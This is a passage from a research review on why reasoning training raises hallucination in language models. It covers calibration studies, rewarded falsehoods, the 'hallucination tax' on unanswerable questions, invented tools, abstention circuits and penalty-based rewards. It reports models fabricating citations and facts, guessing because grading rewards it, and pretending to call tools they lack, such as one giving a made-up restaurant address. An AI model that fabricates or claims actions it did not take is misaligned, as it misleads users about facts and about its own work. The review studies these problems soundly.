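Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and treated its share of the ten as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten on each of 100 questions and is right on 70 of them, the gap for those questions is 0.20.

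The error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full recipe. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, which had reinforcement learning alone. It also rose for the two distilled models, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. These changes are consistent with the accuracy results, but each training method was tested on only one or two models.

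A badly calibrated model might still contain an internal signal of whether its answer will be correct. Yao and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict this from the model's activations at the end of a question. They report that the probe's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.8% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and from 53.9% to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone and distillation alone each destroy part of the signal.

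These figures do not support that conclusion, because nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical, to the decimal, to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA. They also make little sense as probe accuracies. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would be right about 84.5% of the time. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the wrong column.

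### A comparison of twelve models

Li and Ng compared six ordinary models with six reasoning models on three tests. In TruthfulQA, the model answers 817 questions and a judge model decides whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA uses the same method with 450 questions in Chinese. In HaluEval-QA, the model is given a question and two candidate answers and must choose the correct one.

The reasoning models hallucinated far more on all three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers (correct choices for HaluEval-QA) for some of these models and for two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested later in the paper.

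| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 23.2 | 29.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

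Li and Ng then read 200 of the HaluEval-QA questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. Most of R1's errors came from a wrong step in its reasoning. The next most common error was giving an answer that did not match its sound reasoning. In some cases, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. Because the sample included only questions that V3 answered correctly, it cannot show how often R1's reasoning led to the right answer when V3 was wrong.

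### Where the two studies really conflict

Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models are distilled versions of R1, with no reinforcement learning of their own. Yao and colleagues found that distillation lowers factual accuracy, so the two studies agree on these models. Only the results for R1 and QwQ-32B are evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

Several of the scores are also too low for ignorance to explain. A model that knows nothing and guesses between two options will get about 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 11.6%. If it really preferred the false answer that consistently, reversing its choices would give 88% accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 33.5%, although it answered 63.0% of trivia questions correctly without options in Yao and colleagues' test. Even the ordinary Qwen and Llama models in the table scored below 50%.

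Unfinished outputs and answers in the wrong format are more plausible causes. Li and Ng's list of errors includes incomplete text and answers that failed to match the reference. They also sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0, while Yao and colleagues used 0.6 for R1 and its distilled versions. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent, and a long chain of reasoning has more points where such a token can cause an error. These failures matter to users, but they differ from confidently inventing facts.

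The two studies therefore conflict only over R1 and V3, the one pair for which both report scores. R1 gave more right answers than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but fewer truthful ones on TruthfulQA. Both results can be correct. Yao and colleagues' grader had a separate category for questions a model did not attempt, but they report only accuracy, which treats an abstention like a wrong answer. Out of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, V3 would get 238 right and R1 would get 285. If, for illustration, V3 declined 300 of them and R1 declined 100, V3 would give 462 wrong answers and R1 would give 615, so R1 would be more accurate but would also fabricate more. Hu and colleagues cite two studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, which gives some reason to suspect a shift of this kind.

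The tests also require different abilities. Answering a trivia question often means recalling an obscure name, and a long search through related facts may help. Many TruthfulQA questions bring a familiar falsehood to mind, and more reasoning could elaborate on that falsehood instead of correcting it.

In contrast to R1's decline, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's tests, by between 2.9 and 7.6 points. o1 and GPT-4o may not share a starting model, so this comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning no better than the one between R1 and V3.

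### Thinking when answering, and training to think

A comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one changes two things at once. The model's parameters are different, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers. If $A$ is accuracy, the total change splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{new}}^{\text{think}}-A_{\text{old}}^{\text{direct}}=\big(A_{\text{new}}^{\text{think}}-A_{\text{new}}^{\text{direct}}\big)+\big(A_{\text{new}}^{\text{direct}}-A_{\text{old}}^{\text{direct}}\big)$$

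The first bracket is the effect of thinking with the parameters held fixed, and the second is how much training changes the accuracy of direct answers. Yao and colleagues' comparison of R1 with V3 gives only the sum of the two. Their comparison of Qwen3-32B with and without thinking gives only the first bracket, because the same parameters produced both scores. The gains of 0.9 and 4.0 points are evidence that thinking helped that model, but they don't show how training affected its knowledge.

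Prompting experiments isolate the effect of thinking more fully because they don't change the model. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose and medical models on Med-HALT, a benchmark of medical hallucinations, with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step." The tasks include recognizing that none of the offered answers is correct, spotting a nonsensical question, and giving a research paper's title from its database number. Adding the phrase reduced hallucination in various models. Gains were moderate but consistent in recent models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, even though both already reason before they answer.

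Reasoning has an obvious use in the first two tasks, where a model can check the options against each other or notice that a question's premise makes no sense. There is less to reason about when the answer is a single fact that the model either recalls or doesn't. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step prompting on ordinary factual questions helped inconsistently across models and datasets. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that longer thinking does not reliably improve factual accuracy.

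Still, if thinking helps more often than it hurts, it cannot explain MiMo-7B's 30-point drop. The drop more likely comes from how training changed the model, including the quality of its reasoning.

### Training on factual questions

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of training separately from the effect of writing out reasoning. They trained three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The models had to answer directly, without reasoning text, both before and after training. The researchers removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so a model could not improve by memorizing answers.

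| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms, with no real gain on SimpleQA. The same training raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 34.6% to 49.6%. A model graded the answers during both training and testing, so the gains could in principle come from wrong answers that the grader accepted. In a sample of 200 outputs, however, the grader's agreement with human graders rose from 89% before training to 95% after, and it never accepted an answer that the humans rejected.

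The models do not appear to have learned new facts. Yang and colleagues sampled each question up to 256 times and checked whether a right answer appeared at all. After training, one or two samples included a right answer about as often as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 samples the gap mostly closed, so the models could already produce many of these answers before training but rarely did.

DeepMath-Zero and Yang and colleagues' Qwen model are both 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning, without earlier fine-tuning on long reasoning. DeepMath-Zero's TriviaQA accuracy fell by 20 points, while Yang and colleagues' model gained more than 10. Unlike Yang and colleagues' model, DeepMath-Zero started from the pretrained version, trained on mathematics and learned to reason at length. Still, the contrast shows that a right-or-wrong reward does not necessarily damage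 factual recall.

In Yang and colleagues' work, as in Yao and colleagues', both the reward and the test count an abstention as a failure. The models became better at producing right answers, but they may also have given more wrong answers where they used to decline, and the test scores would not show this.

### Three theorems on why hallucination might rise

Li and Ng offer an explanation for the increase they observed, based on three theorems they prove about how a right-or-wrong reward affects training. The theorems also motivate their training method, FSPO, which adds rewards for factual steps.

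The first theorem concerns noise. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers correctly and let $\ell$ be the size of the update that one correct answer produces. With no baseline subtracted, a sampled update has size $\ell$ with probability $p$ and is zero otherwise, so its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(g)=p(1-p)\,\ell^2 .$$

This variance is low in absolute terms when $p$ is small, although Li and Ng say it is extremely high. It peaks at $0.25\,\ell^2$ when $p=0.5$ and is only $0.0099\,\ell^2$ when $p=0.01$. However, the noise grows relative to the average update, $p\,\ell$, as $p$ shrinks. The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$. So the model usually receives no signal on a hard question, and occasionally a large one.

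The noise that comes with rare rewards is a good reason to expect slow and erratic learning, but a weak reason to expect more false statements, because it has no consistent direction and averages out over many samples. Yang and colleagues came close to testing this when they replaced their grader with a rule that accepted only exact matches, which made rewards much rarer. The gains on Natural Questions shrank from 12.7–16.2 points to 1.4–3.7 points, but accuracy still rose for all three models. The rule also rejected right answers in unexpected wording, so the rarity of rewards was not the only thing that changed.

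The second theorem is about entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible answers. A model that gives four answers 25% each has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives a single answer 97% and the other three 1% each has about 0.24 bits. Li and Ng argue that a model has to keep its entropy above some minimum to find rewarded answers, and that the resulting randomness raises the risk of hallucination.

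The proof assumes most of its conclusion. It requires every unexplored answer to keep a probability of at least $\epsilon$, which implies that the entropy cannot be too low. But the training objective does not enforce this minimum. The expected reward is highest when the model always gives a right answer, which is possible with zero entropy. The theorem therefore describes a condition for continued exploration that training may not meet.

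In practice, training seems to make a model's outputs less random. Hu and colleagues review reports that basic reinforcement learning algorithms easily cause entropy to collapse, and that the performance gains come from this collapse. Yang and colleagues' sampling results fit that account, since right answers went from being unlikely to being the most likely. Hu and colleagues also describe a study in which the collapse worsened performance on questions unlike those in training. If reasoning training does harm factual answers, too little randomness is at least as likely a cause as too much.

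The third theorem is that a model can get stuck. If it gives one wrong answer with probability 1, every sample earns zero reward, so the gradient is zero and the model doesn't change. The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a model that never samples a right answer, and a language model gives every token some probability. Whether a model gets stuck in practice depends on how often it samples right answers when they are very unlikely.

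Yang and colleagues trained a model only on questions for which 128 samples from the untrained model had contained no right answer. This produced 83% of the gain from the full data, compared with 70% for an equal number of medium-difficulty questions and 31% for easy ones. A model that fails a question 128 times may still have a small chance of answering it correctly. If that chance is 0.5%, all 128 samples will be wrong about 53% of the time, and about one in 25 groups of eight samples will still contain a right answer for GRPO to reinforce.

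The theorem also treats each question separately, although the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on some questions can therefore correct errors the model consistently makes on others. The trained models correctly answered between 6% and 13% of the test questions that the untrained models had failed in all 128 attempts, with no training on those facts. The lack of progress on SimpleQA suggests that the plateau does occur when a model almost never finds a right answer.

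Even where it applies, the third theorem explains why an old error persists but not where a new one comes from. The first theorem has the same limitation. Only the second predicts that hallucination will increase, and it has the least support.

### Falsehoods that earn a reward

A more direct route to new errors is the one in the Mozart example, where a false statement shares the reward of a correct answer. Atmakuru and Goyal looked for it in six open models, which they trained with GRPO on 3,609 factual questions at a time. During training they collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers, turned each one into a multiple-choice question, and tested whether later versions of the model picked the falsehood. For a false statement $h$ that appeared at step $p$ of a training run with $T$ steps, they define a memorization score:

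$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)\;-\;a(M_p,h)$$

Here $M_j$ is the model at step $j$, and $a$ is 1 if it picks the falsehood and 0 if it picks one of three other options. If the model picked the falsehood for 30% of such statements before the update and for 35% on average afterward, the mean score is 5 percentage points.

The effect averaged 4.83 points and was positive for every model on both datasets. Some of this could have come from a general increase in confidence, so Atmakuru and Goyal repeated the test with false statements that the models had produced on questions outside the training set, and the effect was 0.17 points. Both tests measured whether models picked a falsehood from a list, which is different from writing one unprompted. However, the probability of writing the rewarded falsehoods in response to the original question also rose sharply after the update and stayed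 higher.

Meanwhile the models became more accurate on test questions, so the training would look like an improvement if only accuracy were measured. Over two passes through the data, accuracy rose by 3.2 points on TriviaQA and by 8.9 points on QuALITY, a set of questions about articles and short books that had been used beforehand to further pretrain the models.

The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where only one or two of the sampled outputs were correct. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this may be because GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. Questions of this kind contributed most to recall in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which had no reasoning text, but they reinforce the most falsehoods when a model reasons first. A penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the memorization score on QuALITY by only about half a point, and a further pass through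 the data did not erase the falsehoods.

In a last variation, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", which was then the right choice. The models chose it 7.2 percentage points less often after training had rewarded the falsehood. The largest drop was for Qwen3-30B-A3B on QuALITY, from 41.6% to 24.0%. False statements from questions outside the training set showed no consistent change.

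## Why models learn to guess at unanswerable questions and invent missing tools

When a question has no answer or a request requires a tool the model doesn't have, the right response is to decline, as with Atmakuru and Goyal's "None of the above" questions. Training that scores only final answers rarely rewards declining, because nearly all of its questions have answers.

### The incentive to guess

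Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly would then score 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

They also claim that this kind of grading is widespread. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, and under its guidelines an abstention may score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Language models also grade some of the other benchmarks and occasionally accept wrong answers, which slightly increases the reward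 for guessing.

GRPO creates the same incentive. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains one right guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. The right guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven outputs get −0.38 each. The five guesses average +0.23, compared with −0.38 for the abstentions, so training makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely, even though four of the five guesses were wrong.

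The argument identifies the best strategy for a given score, but it doesn't show how far training moves a real model toward that strategy. It is also a weaker explanation of why a model sounds certain than of why it answers at all, because a checker that extracts only the final number gives "probably 6" the same score as "6".

The argument also does not apply directly to unanswerable questions. If no answer can be right, guessing and abstaining both earn 0, so GRPO reinforces neither. If training makes models guess at such questions, they must have learned to guess from questions that do have answers.

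### Objections, and an experiment on citations

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal to Kalai and colleagues, argues that better scoring cannot fix hallucination because a language model "has no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding". In its account, a model trained on a benchmark that rewarded abstention still could not tell when to abstain. It would only learn which contexts tend to precede the words "I don't know". But correct answers are also learned sequences of words, so the objection depends on whether models carry any usable signal that a question is unanswerable, which experiments can test.

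Another objection is that hallucination is inevitable whatever the incentives. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) support this with a diagonal argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on, which makes every model wrong on at least one question. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

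The two results are compatible because they treat abstentions differently. The diagonal proof counts any output that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know". A second proof, about whether computer programs eventually stop, allows the model to output only 0 or 1, so it cannot abstain. These theorems show that no model can answer every question correctly, which is weaker than showing that a model must make things up. Mohsin and colleagues also list benchmarks that reward confident fabrication among the sources of hallucination, so there is little dispute about the incentive.

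In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models invent references because training rewards it, and registered the predictions before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third called for well-known sources, a third for real but rarely cited sources that the models had probably not memorized, and a third for sources that didn't exist. If a model invents references only because it can't produce real ones, it should respond similarly to questions about obscure and nonexistent sources. If training has rewarded fabrication, it should respond differently to the two.

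Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7% across twelve versions of open models. The rise was not concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, although Naboulsi had predicted it would be. An analysis of fifteen versions found no such effect, despite an 83% chance of detecting one of the expected size if it existed.

Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in models with only pretraining. Rewarding models for looking well sourced could cause this, but so could ordinary instruction training, since a model trained to do what the prompt asks will supply references when asked. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is responsible would require changing it during training.

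### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran an experiment close to that one. They changed some of the training questions and changed which response to those questions earned the reward.

The SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) dataset is built from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems. OpenAI's o3-mini made problems unanswerable by deleting a necessary fact, making one ambiguous, adding an impossible condition, referring to something absent from the problem, or removing the question itself. It could also leave a problem unchanged if no rewrite would look plausible. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample and judged about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's incorrect rewrites were often still solvable or obviously broken.

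In one of the original problems, the task is to find which number was erased from a list of consecutive positive integers starting with 1, given that the rest average 35 7/17. The answer is 7. The rewritten problem omits the condition that the numbers start with 1, so the answer could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. A model with standard training assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained partly on SUM answered "I don't know". That earns the full reward, even though the model wrongly claimed that infinitely many combinations would give the same average.

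Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO and instructed them in every problem to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer to a solvable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. When the training data contains no SUM problems, this is the right-or-wrong reward that Kalai and colleagues describe.

Standard training on solvable problems lowered the refusal rate of all four models on three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of math problems that people had labeled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax and report reductions of more than 80%, relative to low starting rates. Before training, the models' average refusal rates were between 0 and about 20%, so they already answered most of the unanswerable questions.

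The scoring may also have missed some refusals, because it counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final answer box. A model that explained in its own words that a fact was missing would be scored as hallucinating.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems. The table gives percentages after standard training, then after training with the replacements.

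| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusals, unanswerable questions** | | | | |
| UMWP (mathematics) | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SUM (mathematics) | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| SelfAware (factual) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| **Accuracy, solvable problems** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
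| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The three larger models refused far more often than they had before any training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed on mathematics, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% when SUM problems made up 30% of the data. The high rates on UMWP suggest that the models did not merely learn to spot o3-mini's editing, since people had labeled those questions.

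Average accuracy on the five solvable tests fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points. The largest drops were on AMC 2023. Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs, but these drops are still the least certain because the test has only 40 problems.

Some loss of this kind follows from the reward. Suppose a model believes that a problem is unanswerable with probability $u$, and that it would solve the problem with probability $p$ if there is an answer. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so refusing is better when

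$$p<\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

A model that could not tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would set $u$ to the share of SUM problems in its training. If that share is 10%, it should refuse any problem it has less than an 11% chance of solving. At 30%, the threshold is 43%, and at 50% it should refuse everything it isn't certain to solve. A model that is better at detecting unanswerable problems would refuse fewer problems it could have solved. In the experiment, raising the share from zero to 50% lowered average accuracy from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, so both models could clearly tell many of the problems apart.

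### Selective refusals and blanket refusals

The most striking result in the table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rise from 9% to 99% on SelfAware. SelfAware's questions are factual, such as where all aliens are located, but the training contained only mathematics. Shi and colleagues infer that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

However, all 1,032 SelfAware questions in this test are unanswerable, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 100%. To show that a model refuses selectively, a test must also include answerable questions of the same kind, and the model must refuse few of them.

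For mathematics, the solvable problems provide this check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still solved 85% of GSM8K, so it refused at most 15% of them. There was no such check for factual questions. The model may have recognized that nobody knows where aliens are, or it may have learned to decline anything that didn't look like a solvable mathematics problem, in which case it might also decline to name the capital of France.

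The SUM reward also leaves the original incentive to guess in place on questions that have answers. A refusal earns 0, the same as a mistake, so a model that is sure an answer exists still earns more on average by guessing, even at 20% confidence. To remove that incentive, the reward would have to give credit for abstaining on answerable questions too, or penalize errors.

### Inventing missing tools

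Many developers now connect language models to tools such as web search, calendars and payment systems. The model writes a structured request, and other software carries it out and returns the result. Tool access should reduce fabrication, since a model can look up the weather instead of guessing it. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. A model can also invent a tool when it lacks the one it needs.

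Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built a benchmark from 296 tools to test whether models invent missing ones. In the first test, the model has no tools, and the user asks it to use one by name, such as get_restaurant_address to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed to use the tool and reported the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the second test, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user wants a weather report, and the user describes the task without naming the tool it requires.

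Annotators removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged a response to be a hallucination if the tested model claimed to use a missing tool, made up a new one, or answered directly as if it had the information. It counted responses as correct if they said the tool was unavailable or showed how one might call it if it existed.

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require several tool calls. As the reward rose, the model hallucinated more often on both tests. Its hallucination rate went from 34.8% to 90.2% when it had no tool, and from 54.7% to 100% when it had an irrelevant one. This is not very surprising, because the SynTool tasks supply the tools that a solution needs, so training rewards the model for calling tools but not for noticing that one is missing.

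The second experiment is harder to dismiss because its training involved no tools. Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and both hallucination rates again rose as mathematics accuracy improved. Yin and colleagues propose that training on confident chains of reasoning teaches a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible content. A simpler possible explanation, which the hallucination tax supports, is that the model never saw a problem it should decline. Training on a mixture of solvable and unanswerable mathematics problems, then repeating the tool tests, could help separate the two explanations.

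Yin and colleagues also compared existing models with and without reasoning. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Comparison | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct → Thinking | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
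| Qwen3-235B, Instruct → Thinking | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi-K2, Instruct → Thinking | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

All fourteen rates are higher for the reasoning version. Some of the differences are only a few responses, such as 12 versus 16 out of 296 for Qwen3-8B without a tool, but chance is unlikely to explain why they all go in the same direction. In two rows, thinking is switched on and off without changing the parameters, which shows that writing out reasoning can itself increase invention.

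The prompt may have contributed to the high rates in the second test. It tells the model to call functions if needed and gives an example that ends with a weather report, but it doesn't say that the model may decline.

### Thinking first, or learning the task better

Yin and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call tools without thinking and another to think first. The table shows each copy's result on the test with no tools and its reward on the SynTool tasks.

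| Model | Hallucination rate, no tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think first | 90.2% | 0.45 |

Reinforcement learning raised the hallucination rate by 6.6 points without thinking and by 55.4 points with it. From these numbers alone, reasoning appears to cause most of the increase.

But the model that thought first also learned the task far better. Its reward rose by 0.23, almost four times as much as the other model's 0.06. If hallucination grows with success at calling tools, this greater success alone would make the model hallucinate more. If hallucination rose in proportion to reward, at the rate seen without thinking, an increase of 0.23 would add about 25 points and bring the rate to about 60%. The actual rate was 90.2%, so thinking may have a separate effect, but this estimate is rough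 because the relationship may not be linear.

A fairer comparison would match the two models on reward. Yin and colleagues saved the thinking model every 100 training steps, so they could test a version saved when its reward was about 0.28. If that version already hallucinated much more than 41.4% of the time, the case against reasoning would be considerably stronger.

The abstract of one version of the paper says that the experiments "demonstrate a causal relationship" between strengthening reasoning and tool hallucination, while the conclusion of another version describes the effect as "most closely associated with reasoning itself rather than RL training in general". The second wording fits the evidence better. The researchers controlled the training and measured the model throughout, so the experiments show that these training runs increased hallucination, but they do not establish which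 part of the training was responsible.

Measurements of the models' internal activations don't settle it either. Yin and colleagues compared activations before and after training, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. After mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. They suggest that this training disrupted how the model represents tool requests. After training on tool tasks, however, similarity fell by about the same amount for both kinds of prompt, so disruption specific to tool requests can't explain the rise in hallucination after that training.

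Telling the fully trained model not to use any tool it hadn't been given lowered the no-tool hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered it to 55.8%. The better responses stated that a tool was missing, or used the tool correctly when it was available. The model still invented tools more often than before reinforcement learning, and its SynTool reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of nearly half of what it had gained on the task.

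### Detecting that a question has no answer

A model might answer an unanswerable question because its activations don't distinguish the question from an ordinary one, or because they do but the model answers anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of the second possibility. It cites *AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) as one of three evaluations that document the problem. Together, the three cover questions that ask about the unknown future, rest on false premises, lack context or are vaguely worded. Even leading models abstain unreliably on such questions, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixes this.

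Nguyen and colleagues studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The researchers collected the tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and called this set $\mathcal A$. All other tokens form the commitment set $\mathcal C$. For a question $x$, the commit-abstain margin is

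$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal C}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal A}z_t(x),$$

where $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$. A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering. For one unanswerable question, the margin of Qwen 3.5 4B was +3.25, and the model answered. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin carries information about answerability. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, averaged over the ten models and three datasets. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, meaning the signal lowered the margin too little to prevent an answer.

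To find where this happens, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward layer, the two main kinds of component in these models. A gate near 1 leaves a component's output unchanged, and a gate near 0 switches it off. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the gates to open and then while pushing them all to close. They identified the important components as those whose gates resisted the push. These made up a median of 5.2% of all components, and the researchers call them the commit-abstain circuit.

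Components that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining tend to act later. When the model abstains, the margin between the two typically grows in favor of answering through about the first 80% of the layers, then swings sharply in favor of abstaining. On unanswerable questions that the model answers, this shift comes too late or is too weak.

The labels for the two groups are only approximate. Removing the components labeled as promoting answering turned 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made the models abstain more. It also made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question, so these components seem to help distinguish questions as well as push toward an answer.

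Moderately strengthening the abstention components lowered the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of declining answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. This tradeoff is why high refusal rates are hard to interpret on tests that contain only unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so none of this shows that the training produced the pattern. One way to find out would be to measure the margin in Shi and colleagues' models. If standard training raised it equally for all questions, the models would have become more inclined to answer without losing the ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The margin also describes only the moment before the first token, and a reasoning model may write thousands more before it answers.

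However, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and it cut mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. For the kinds of question they tested, this contradicts the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a model has no way to detect missing grounds for an answer.

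## Rewarding admissions of ignorance and accurate confidence

Shi and colleagues' reward still favored guessing on questions that have answers. A developer can remove that incentive by giving errors a lower reward than abstentions, or by asking the model to state its confidence and scoring how accurate that confidence is.

### Making an error cost more than an abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns on average

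$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1.$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when $p$ is above 50%. A model that is 40% sure loses 0.2 on average by guessing.

A larger penalty raises the threshold, which is $L/(1+L)$ when an error costs $L$. To set the threshold at a chosen confidence $t$, solve for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

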